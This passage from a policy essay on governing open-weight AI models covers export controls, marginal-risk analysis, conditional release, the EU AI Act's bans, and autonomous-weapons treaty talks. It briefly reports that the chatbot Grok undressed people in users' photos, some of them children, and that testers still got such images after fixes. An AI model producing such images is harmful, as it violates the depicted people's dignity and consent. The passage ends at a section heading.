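According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, more and more countries want control over how AI is built, deployed and governed within their borders, which is what "AI sovereignty" usually means. CNAS (2026) observed in February that many of them were hedging against the possibility that Washington would restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. The Commerce Department's order four months later was an example of what they were hedging against. Lawfare noted that Japan's Sakana soon advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

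An index of such efforts, described by one of its compilers in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, lists 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models, and the developers of 40 disclose how they built them. Nineteen started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch, and four did both. At least 23 of the 50 therefore depend wholly or partly on weights that someone else published.

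Open models often come from Chinese developers. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that adopting these models uncritically replaces one dependency with another. A September article in Lawfare compares them to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese firms once sold to countries such as Ethiopia, which then found it hard to switch suppliers. Even though the weights are free, adopters may come to depend on the technology around them.

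Beijing could also stop supplying the weights. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but exempts access through programming interfaces. If China adopts the draft in that form, a foreign ministry could still send questions to a model in China but might not be allowed to run the same model at home. Sovereignty projects are meant to end that reliance on models hosted abroad.

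Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, thought the draft could mark a shift away from China's long-standing support for open models. A columnist in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) thought Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so.

Neither government can disable a copy that is already on a ministry's own servers. Open weights protect a state well against losing the model it has, but they do not guarantee access to the next version. Last year's model is probably good enough for a tax office that sorts letters, but a cyber defence agency facing attackers with newer models would be in a much worse position.

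### The marginal-risk test

Whether a particular release is worth its dangers depends on what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to assess this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst names a specific threat, estimates the risk that would exist without the open model, and identifies the defences already in place. The analyst then examines the evidence that the model adds to that risk, assesses how easily defenders could deal with the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The marginal risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, both after accounting for defences.

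In the phishing example, with invented figures, a gang sends 100,000 emails to office workers. Filters stop 99 per cent of them, so 1,000 arrive. A standard message gets passwords from one per cent of the people who receive it. A new open model would write personal messages that fool two per cent, but an older open model already fools 1.9 per cent.

| How the gang writes its emails | Victims if 1,000 emails arrive | Victims if a better filter lets 500 through |
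|---|---|---|
| By hand, with one standard message | 10 | 5 |
| With the older open model | 19 | 9.5 |
| With the new open model | 20 | 10 |

The gang would have 20 victims with the new model and 19 without it, so the marginal risk of the release is one victim. Withholding the model would spare that one person, while improving the filter would spare ten, and the filter works whichever tool the gang uses. This comparison depends heavily on the baseline. If no older model existed, withholding the new one would spare ten people, as many as improving the filter would.

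This dependence is also the test's weakness. If there are ten victims to begin with and ten successive models each add one more, the number of victims doubles, although no single release looks important. An analyst can guard against this by also comparing each model with the situation at a fixed date, such as the start of 2024.

Results also go out of date. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor summarised the first applications of the test, reporting that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for fake nudes. The finding on fake nudes is consistent with the websites in the Sol Ecom case. The finding on software flaws needs to be reassessed because leading models can now turn real browser flaws into working attacks.

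### Adapting to capabilities that have spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) turns the preference for defences into a programme. It assumes that a capability will eventually spread, and identifies points for intervention between the use of a system and its final effects. Society can avoid a harmful use, for instance by punishing it. It can also defend against it, so that an attempt does no damage, or remedy the damage afterwards. With phishing, prosecution may discourage the gang, a second login step makes a stolen password useless, and a refund restores the victim's savings.

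Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want governments to add teams that watch for AI-enabled attacks, a national system for reporting incidents, and joint exercises for cyber and biological emergencies. They also want tighter oversight of laboratory equipment and materials used to make weapons. These measures do not depend on knowing which model an attacker used.

Some defences have improved measurably. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The teams agreed to publish their systems, so small organisations can use them too. Özcan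 and colleagues report that Guardian, a scanner that works with Hugging Face, has made a more modest contribution by helping to find security flaws in thousands of open models.

However, a software fix protects only those who install it. A hospital, for example, may run a scanner on software that its maker stopped updating years ago. Stronger defences can also depend on restriction. Project Glasswing, the most ambitious defensive effort of 2026, relied on keeping Mythos from the public while its partners fixed their software.

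Compensating fraud victims can also improve defence. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, whether or not the criminals used AI to clone a voice. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it split the cost. Banks that receive stolen money previously had little reason to look for the accounts that criminals use, but now they lose money if they don't.

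Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for DNA from dangerous organisms. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used openly available software to design altered versions of dangerous proteins, and found that screening programs missed many of them. The makers then updated the programs, which caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to still work. But the updates help only where companies screen their orders, and screening remains voluntary in much of the world.

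All these figures describe how well a defence performs, which is easier to measure than how much harm it prevents. Successful attacks could increase even as defenders block more orders or repair more flaws.

### Harms that nobody can repair

A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can compensate the people who die in a pandemic. Critics of open release accept that adaptation works for frequent, limited harms, from which defenders can learn. They doubt that it works when the first serious failure might kill millions. Vaccines and better ventilation in public buildings take years, whereas a model spreads around the world in a day. (How long defenders actually have depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones.)

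Özcan and colleagues stress that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. Since nobody can recall published weights, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can only warn people. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a shorter piece also from the Centre for Future Generations, compares each new release to an uncontrolled experiment.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the hard parts of making a biological weapon have always been obtaining materials, growing the organism safely and spreading it, rather than finding information. Each step gives the authorities a chance to stop a terrorist. Narayanan and Kapoor also want testers to look for new attack abilities early, so that defenders can prepare. Their argument is good when a laboratory supplier would notice the attacker, but much weaker if a model can guide a beginner through the practical steps or if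 the attacker is a state with its own laboratories.

Experts differ on how close AI is to being able to create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports from 2025, by the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND, which both found that AI could not yet do this. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools, while RAND tested general models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the reports' shared finding is now less reliable.

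Gomes opposes broad restriction but concedes that access limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities. This seems right. The case for openness is strong where the harm is limited and defences already exist, as with phishing, but weak where a single successful misuse would do irreversible harm. If that harm is large enough, even a small marginal risk matters.

### Release under conditions

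Several proposals try to keep most of the benefits of openness while withholding the most dangerous models. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish most models freely but require evidence that the most capable ones are safe before they are released. Developers could share a model above an agreed danger threshold only with researchers whose credentials had been verified, much as UK Biobank shares medical data only with approved scientists. Others could run experiments on the model in a "sandbox", a closed environment that does not give them the weights. If even that were unsafe, the developer would not release the model at all.

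Such a system needs a common way to measure danger, and companies have not had one. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic applied extra protections to its Opus 4 model because it might help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher on general tests. General scores do not measure skill with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody had applied the same danger test to both. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that a model which passes a badly set threshold spreads globally, so an error in one country affects all the others.

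China may adopt tiered controls on open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect it to release basic models freely, require security reviews for the most advanced and keep the most sensitive within China. In July, officials discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links to concern about the models' hacking abilities. China would presumably set its thresholds according to its own security interests, which may differ from those of the countries that download the models.

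Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if people will download open models anyway, the United States should compete by prioritising the development of safer ones. This could help the many users who never alter a model's safeguards, but it would do little about people who remove them or prefer a less cautious model.

Gomes would build the conditions into new AI chips, which would keep a signed record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations, and report regularly to an oversight body. A chip that missed a report would lose some capability. The weights could then circulate widely while the oversight body could still see the heaviest computing. Older chips would remain outside the scheme for years, and many harmful uses need only an ordinary computer.

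The plan also brings back the problem that made states want open models, because a foreign authority could slow down the chips they rely on. Gomes cites a warning that even allies might refuse to buy such chips. He proposes requiring several parties to approve any restriction, so that no government or manufacturer could impose one alone. That would make a repeat of the June order much harder, but governments would first have to agree on who those parties are.

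## The view that harmful uses should be banned by law and by treaty

The main argument for legal bans is that a statute binds everyone the courts can reach, while a contract binds only the people who accept it. A statute can therefore cover a downstream developer who has never read a licence and a supplier willing to sell what a more careful competitor refuses. The website operators in *People v. Sol Ecom* broke a model licence without consequence, but some of their sites closed because of state and federal law. Henderson and Lemley, who doubt that AI licences are enforceable, would rather have legislatures than companies set limits on AI use.

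A statute can also protect people who are not party to the developer's contract with its users. A woman shown in a faked photograph never accepted the developer's terms and can hardly sue over a breach of them, but a legislature can give her the right to sue over the photograph. And because voters can replace legislators, a legal ban avoids the complaint that nobody elected the developer.

However, no national law binds a foreign army. States mostly accept limits on their forces through agreements with other states, so supporters of bans also want treaties.

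### The EU's list of prohibited practices

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain uses outright, no matter who supplies the system. The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2025).

| Prohibited practice | What stays legal |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm | Ordinary advertising and persuasion |
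| Scoring people on their social behaviour, then treating them badly in an unrelated matter | Judging a loan application on the applicant's finances |
| Predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime | Helping an officer assess facts that already link a person to a crime |
| Scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database | Collecting pictures of particular people |
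| Reading emotions at work or in schools | Doing so for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by face or body to infer race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Sorting by visible traits such as hair colour |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Searching, with authorisation, for missing people or suspects in certain serious crimes, or to stop an imminent attack |

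Some of these bans closely resemble terms in developers' own policies. OpenAI, for example, also forbids predicting crime from profiling alone. A company that sells worldwide may find it easier to copy a European ban into its general policy than to keep separate lists, which would give the ban some effect outside Europe.

The bans apply both to deployers and to the providers that put a system on the market. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A hypothetical nudification site with annual sales of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €140,000, not much more than Briver paid in San Francisco. Each member state also decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies, so a police force that misuses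 facial recognition may risk less than the company that sold it the software.

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in INNOQ's *Article 2*, but fines are hard to collect abroad. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of faces from the internet and sold searches of them to police. Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it nearly €100 million between 2022 and 2024 under older privacy law. Clearview had no office in the EU and disputed that the law applied to it, and the authorities struggled to collect. The AI Act now explicitly bans this kind of scraping, but the ban does not give regulators any assets to seize. The Act works much better against foreign companies that have customers, staff or bank accounts in Europe.

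### Armies, intelligence services and exports

The bans do not reach many of the most serious disputes, because the Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The exemption applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. It also applies to a civilian product when someone uses it for one of these purposes, according to the recital quoted by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. If a shopping centre and an army both used the same emotion-recognition software on their staff, the Act would apply only to the shopping centre's use.

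Both of Anthropic's exceptions in its dispute with the Pentagon concerned uses of this kind. The AI Act would not stop a European defence ministry from using a model for autonomous weapons, and an intelligence service that wanted to profile the population could invoke national security.

The scope of the exemption is uncertain. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* traces it to the final stage of the negotiations and warns that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. For example, the ban on live facial recognition applies if the police use cameras to identify people at a demonstration and keep order, but probably not if an intelligence service uses the same cameras to look for foreign agents. A government can't settle the question just by labelling a use "national security", because the EU's highest court has held in cases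 about phone records that national security does not remove every such measure from EU law. However, people can challenge the cameras in court only if they know about them.

The Act also lets European companies export AI systems that it bans within the EU. Article 5 prohibits placing these systems on the EU market, putting them into service there or using them there, but it does not prohibit exporting them. While the Act was under negotiation, Amnesty International objected in *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* that lawmakers seemed ready to allow the export of technologies they considered too dangerous for Europeans. After the deal, it named social scoring as an example of such a technology. Separate EU export rules require a licence for some surveillance equipment, and national governments decide case by case whether to grant one.

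This gap weakens the moral argument for the bans more than the practical one. If European companies stopped selling scoring software, buyers could probably get it from a Chinese or American supplier. But a bloc that bans a practice as a violation of human dignity has little standing to criticize the buyers if it lets its own companies sell them the tools.

### Grok and the ban on nudification

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs to undress the people in them. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask for her in a bikini or transparent clothing, and Grok would post the picture publicly under the original. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised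 images in eleven days. xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, but xAI did not enforce it on its own product.

Governments used the laws available to them. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in the second week of January 2026 and restored it within weeks, after X promised safeguards. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and the British government quickly brought into force a new offence of creating such images. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which governs how large platforms deal with illegal content.

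xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users, then said it had blocked Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. Journalists still obtained such images in later tests. Even so, xAI changed its product within about two weeks, whereas the San Francisco suit took well over a year to close eleven sites. X is a large business that depends on advertisers, app stores and access to national markets, and each of these gave governments a way to put pressure on it. Public anger and bad publicity were pushing in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much of the change the regulators caused.

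The scandal also exposed a gap in the AI Act, because nothing in Article 5 clearly covered a general-purpose system that digitally undressed people. The amendments the Commission had proposed in November 2025 were mainly meant to simplify the Act and delay some duties, and they did not include a ban on nudification. Parliament and the member states added one after the scandal. One of Parliament's negotiators called the ban "a key part" of its negotiating mandate in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The amendment became law in July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

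The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if its system exists for that purpose, like the sites in the Sol Ecom case. A provider also breaks it if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it. Grok in January 2026 would fit this second description. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material, so an illustrator who uses a badly protected image model for landscapes does not break it.

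The second rule matters most for open-weight models. Suppose a laboratory publishes an image model that refuses to undress real people, and somebody retrains it on pornography and opens a website for undressing people. The website's operator is liable because of the site's purpose. The laboratory probably isn't, as long as the retraining counts as a significant modification. It would be much more likely to be liable if users could get the same pictures from the original model just by rewording a request. The law does not specify how much retraining is significant. The Commission is consulting on guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), and its guidelines on the older bans do not bind the EU's courts.

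Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that a model has no way to determine whether the person in a picture consented. The law also deals with this difficulty, by requiring anyone who offers a system intended for intimate images to provide a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A provider that can't do this can't sell the system.

### The first day of enforcement

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Their main concession to the law seemed to be a box or pop-up in which users confirm that they have consent.

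Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a woman who did not exist, to avoid using a real person's photograph. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing her without payment, and six showed a nude image for free. A site could argue that these images were legal because the ban protects only identifiable people, but it would have to explain how it knew that the woman was not real. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how sites process pictures or a legal way to test the sites with photographs donated by volunteers.

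*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the tenth site, which was governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down. That would fit a ban that mainly frightens operators whom a European authority can find, though one site is weak evidence. The Commission formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. This was probably a better use of the first day than writing to anonymous operators, because the sites depend on large companies. Mantzarlis found that they relied on Cloudflare and Google, that one site's parent platform advertised on Meta, and that at least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

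Enforcement is split in a way that favours action against big companies. The amendment gives the Commission power over AI systems built into very large platforms, which would include Grok on X. A separate nudification site usually falls to a national authority, and Austria had not yet named one when the ban began, according to Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, had identified the same weakness in older EU rules, whose strictest duties fall on the largest platforms while most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites. They found that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in deepfake pornography or in association with it. They want the law to require hosts, domain registrars, payment firms and app stores to check whom they serve, and they want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models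 and the "gateway" sites that advertise nudifiers.

The first-day count shows that passing the law did not make most operators leave voluntarily, but it is weak evidence of what the ban will achieve in a year.

Legislatures can loosen rules as well as tighten them. The amendment that banned nudification also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the law firm Cooley points out. But unlike OpenAI and Google when they dropped their military bans, the EU needed votes in Parliament and among the member states, and opponents had months to object in public.

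### The talks on autonomous weapons

The AI Act's preamble justifies the military exemption partly on the ground that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" (quoted from Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*). International law does not yet have a specific rule on autonomous weapons. States have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols.

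In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to agree on bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026 (Al-Monitor, 2026). Also in 2023, 164 states voted for a resolution on these weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to the ICRC (2024). Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was close to "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*).

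Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes the treaty that supporters of a ban want, which would prohibit weapons whose effects their operators cannot predict and weapons designed to attack people. Neither ban would cover an autonomous system that shoots down incoming missiles if its operator understood how it behaved, so armies could keep the type of autonomous weapon they already rely on most.

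The CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, was supposed to start negotiations on these ideas. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. But the 128 parties decide by consensus, which in effect gives each a veto. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war was enough, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

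*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the negotiating text was weakened. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. During the last night, the proposed protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, under the draft, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

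An expert group will now draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The group had no instrument to draft before, and the Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. But Russia and the United States can veto a binding text in 2028, as they did in 2026, and Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

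Russia's legal argument is partly right, because the law of war applies to every weapon. But that law leaves open how much of a targeting decision a machine may make. When a machine chooses a target that no person saw, it is also much harder to hold anyone responsible for a mistake. Most governments at the conference therefore thought existing law did not fit automated targeting.

Voluntary agreements have done no better. A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023, where both the United States and China endorsed a mild call to action. In 2024 China declined to endorse the follow-up text. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the non-binding declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. If the two leading AI powers will not endorse principles that would barely constrain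 them, they are unlikely to accept a treaty with inspections soon, although they also talk to each other directly.

### Chemical weapons, landmines and spyware

Refusal by powerful states does not always doom a ban. Earlier agreements on weapons and surveillance tools produced very different results.

| | Chemical weapons | Anti-personnel mines | Commercial spyware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, binding | Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, binding | Pall Mall Process code of practice of 2025, voluntary |
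| Who stayed out | Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed, and Israel signed but did not ratify | The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, among others | Israel, home of the best-known maker, and many governments that buy spyware |
| How breaches come to light | Declarations, inspections of industry and investigations of alleged attacks | Members' own yearly reports and monitoring by campaigners | Researchers find traces on victims' phones |
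| What a breach costs | Loss of voting rights, sanctions and, for Syria in 2013, a threat of force | Mostly criticism | Nothing under the code, though some makers have faced American sanctions and lawsuits |

The chemical weapons ban has had the most success. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but let states keep them and provided no inspectors. Iraq was a party when it gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s, and it faced few consequences. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention prohibited possession too, and created an organisation in The Hague to inspect military sites and chemical factories. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, including those of the United States and Russia.

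The convention also gave governments an economic reason to join. Members may not sell certain industrial chemicals to non-members, and since the countries with the largest chemical industries had joined, a government that refused risked losing useful trade.

States have still broken the ban on chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat to bomb, and international investigators later blamed its forces for further attacks. Members suspended its voting rights in 2021, a light punishment for gassing civilians. But the investigators could at least establish what had happened, because sarin and its breakdown products remain in soil, clothing and blood.

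Supporters of the Mine Ban Treaty faced the same problem that supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty face now. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced only weak restrictions on mines in 1996, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate separately, and they finished within about fourteen months. More than 160 states eventually joined. They destroyed tens of millions of mines, and legal exports almost ceased, even from several countries that had refused to sign. The treaty stigmatized mines, and for a time most armies decided they could manage without them.

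In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because Russia, which had never joined, was using mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and keeps a state at war bound until the fighting ends. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay, so withdrawal was not inevitable. But the five states had accepted the ban while they felt safe, and Russia's absence mattered much more to them once they felt threatened.

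No state has left the chemical weapons convention, even though leaving takes only 90 days' notice, half the notice that the mine treaty requires. Ease of exit therefore does not explain the difference between the two treaties.

Spyware is closest to AI in form, since it is software that private companies sell to governments. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024, and more than twenty states endorsed its code of practice the following year. Under the code, states are supposed to control exports, buy spyware responsibly and help victims, but there are no inspectors or penalties. Most of the harm to the industry came from American measures instead. The United States put the Israeli company NSO Group on its Entity List in 2021, which damaged NSO's business, and in 2025 an American court barred NSO from targeting users of the messaging service WhatsApp. These measures worked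 on companies that needed American suppliers, investors or customers. But they depended on one government's policy and did little to the states that had ordered the spying.

### Whether AI resembles the bans that held

Most armies give up relatively little by accepting a ban on chemical weapons, because the gas drifts with the wind and troops with masks and suits can keep fighting. The CCW's clearest success, a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, also concerned a weapon that few generals badly wanted. Autonomy in weapons, by contrast, is becoming more useful. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish its attack alone keeps working when the link fails. In their usefulness to armies, autonomous weapons look much more like mines did in 2025 than like sarin.

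Inspection would also be harder. A chemical plant needs tanks, pipes and raw materials that an inspector can count, whereas a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that does not can be the same aircraft with different software. A government could pass an inspection and install the other software the same day. An attack would leave no evidence comparable to sarin in a blood sample. The wreckage might show that a drone could choose its own target, but the army that launched it would hold the records of whether a person approved the strike.

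The nearest equivalent in AI to a dangerous raw material is a large stock of advanced chips. A treaty limiting the training of the most powerful models could rely on counting these chips. Like export controls on chips, it would not help much against uses that need little computing power.

Trade pressure would also work against an AI treaty if the United States and China stayed out. The Chemical Weapons Convention could shut non-members out of a market because the main chemical producers were members. But the United States and China make most of the leading AI models, and the United States controls much of the supply of advanced chips, so the treaty's members would need American and Chinese products more than those two countries would need the members' trade.

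Nudification is much easier to ban. No government needs fake nudes for its defence, victims can often recognise themselves in the pictures, and many states already treat making or sharing them as wrong. Shultz and colleagues report that the United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. The remaining obstacle is small operators who are hard to find, but police and regulators have some experience with such operators from fraud and piracy.

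A state's mass surveillance of its own population is the hardest harmful use to ban. The government that would enforce the ban wants the information, it can keep the surveillance secret, and its neighbours lose little if it breaks the ban. Even the EU, which bans several forms of surveillance, exempted its members' intelligence services.

The 98 states could write a treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers, as states did for mines in 1997. It would bind their own armies at once, and they could forbid their companies to build the prohibited weapons or supply parts for them. If enough states joined, the treaty might also make the targeting of people by machine disreputable, as happened with mines. But a member bordering a non-member would give up a weapon its likely enemy kept, and Finland left the Mine Ban Treaty after only about fourteen years.

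## Do limits on use survive once others hold the model?

A limit on use can carry over to a model's next holder as a legal duty or as a safeguard the developer trained into the weights. If neither works, the limit lasts only as long as the next holder chooses to respect it. A deployer can also get around limits on function without changing the model.

### What a developer owns

Henderson and Lemley argue that, under American law, the legal duty to follow a model's licence is probably much weaker than most licences suggest. They start with ownership, because a licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. A publisher that prints a novel in breach of its licence infringes the author's copyright, and so does a stranger who prints it with no licence. But if nobody owns a copyright in a model, the developer has nothing to license, and a user who ignores the terms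 may not have needed permission.

American copyright protects the work of human authors, and nobody writes a model's weights. Engineers choose the data and the training method, and an automated process then sets the weights, which are billions of numbers. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and said that the person who writes the prompt is generally not the author of the result. Henderson and Lemley think an engineer who trains a model has a similarly weak claim to its weights. Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and the weights are arguably a method of operation because they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers have no stronger a claim to a model's outputs, and most give any rights in them to the user.

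Courts protect the object code of ordinary programs, which is also a long string of numbers. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because object code translates something a programmer wrote, whereas weights do not translate any human text. A developer could claim rights in the training data, but it seldom owns those rights, and arguing that its weights contain copies of the data would help the authors who are suing AI companies. The developer probably owns the software it supplies for running the model, but users can run the weights with other software.

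### Contract claims

A developer without a copyright could still sue for breach of contract, because a promise about how a model is used can be binding even if the developer doesn't own the model. But federal copyright law may block the suit. It overrides, or "pre-empts", state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and this can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect. Otherwise a company could use a contract to get a monopoly that Congress had withheld.

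American courts disagree about when copyright law overrides contract terms that restrict copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. The appeals court in New York took a different view in a 2022 case in which Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court treated its contract claim as a claim about copying. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that the social network X could not use its terms to stop the company Bright Data from collecting and selling public posts. He thought X was trying to create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted.

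These rulings mainly threaten the terms that bar customers from training a competing model on a model's answers, because those terms restrict copying. A ban on impersonating people or writing malicious software restricts what the user does to others. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a group that feeds social media posts into ChatGPT and publishes the replies as part of a disinformation campaign. OpenAI would own neither the posts nor the replies, but it could argue that it objects to the deception, not the copying. The restrictions that matter most for safety therefore have a better chance in court than the commercial ones, although a judge who followed Alsup's reasoning closely might still reject some of them.

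### People who never agreed

Even a valid contract binds only the people who made it. Meta asks anyone who downloads Llama from its official page to accept the licence with a click, and American courts usually treat that acceptance as a contract. But people often upload copies of models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing. Developers can be careless too. Henderson and Lemley show a public page where Stability AI let visitors use one of its image models without linking to any terms.

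The pass-on clause in behavioural-use licences only partly solves this. If a start-up passes on a laboratory's model without the list of forbidden uses, the laboratory may have a contract claim against the start-up, but it has none against the recipient. Copyright would let the laboratory sue the recipient, because a copyright owner can sue people it has never dealt with. Doubt about copyright ownership therefore weakens open-weight licences much more than the terms of hosted services.

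The main federal law against hacking is unlikely to help developers enforce limits on use. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer do not break that law by using their access for a forbidden purpose. Someone who removes the safeguards from a model on their own computer already has lawful access to the whole model.

### What the terms still achieve

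Henderson and Lemley still see some value in terms of use. A host can close an account without going to court. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer that had built a talking imitation of Dean Phillips, an American presidential candidate, for a group supporting his campaign. Companies may also follow terms that may be unenforceable to avoid an expensive lawsuit, and psychological research suggests that people feel bound by contracts even when the law would not enforce them. Terms can also cover conduct that American legislators may not be able to ban. For example, the First Amendment protects much hate speech from the government, but it does not stop a company from prohibiting that speech in its terms.

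Some legislators already rely on licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain providers to put hidden labels in the content their systems generate, and to require licensees to keep the labelling. A provider that learns that a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much for open-weight models, since a person with a copy of the weights can keep using the model without a licence. However, the act also requires the licensee to stop using the system after revocation. Because that duty comes from a statute, it does not depend on who owns the weights, but enforcing it would still require finding the licensee.

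### The missing test case

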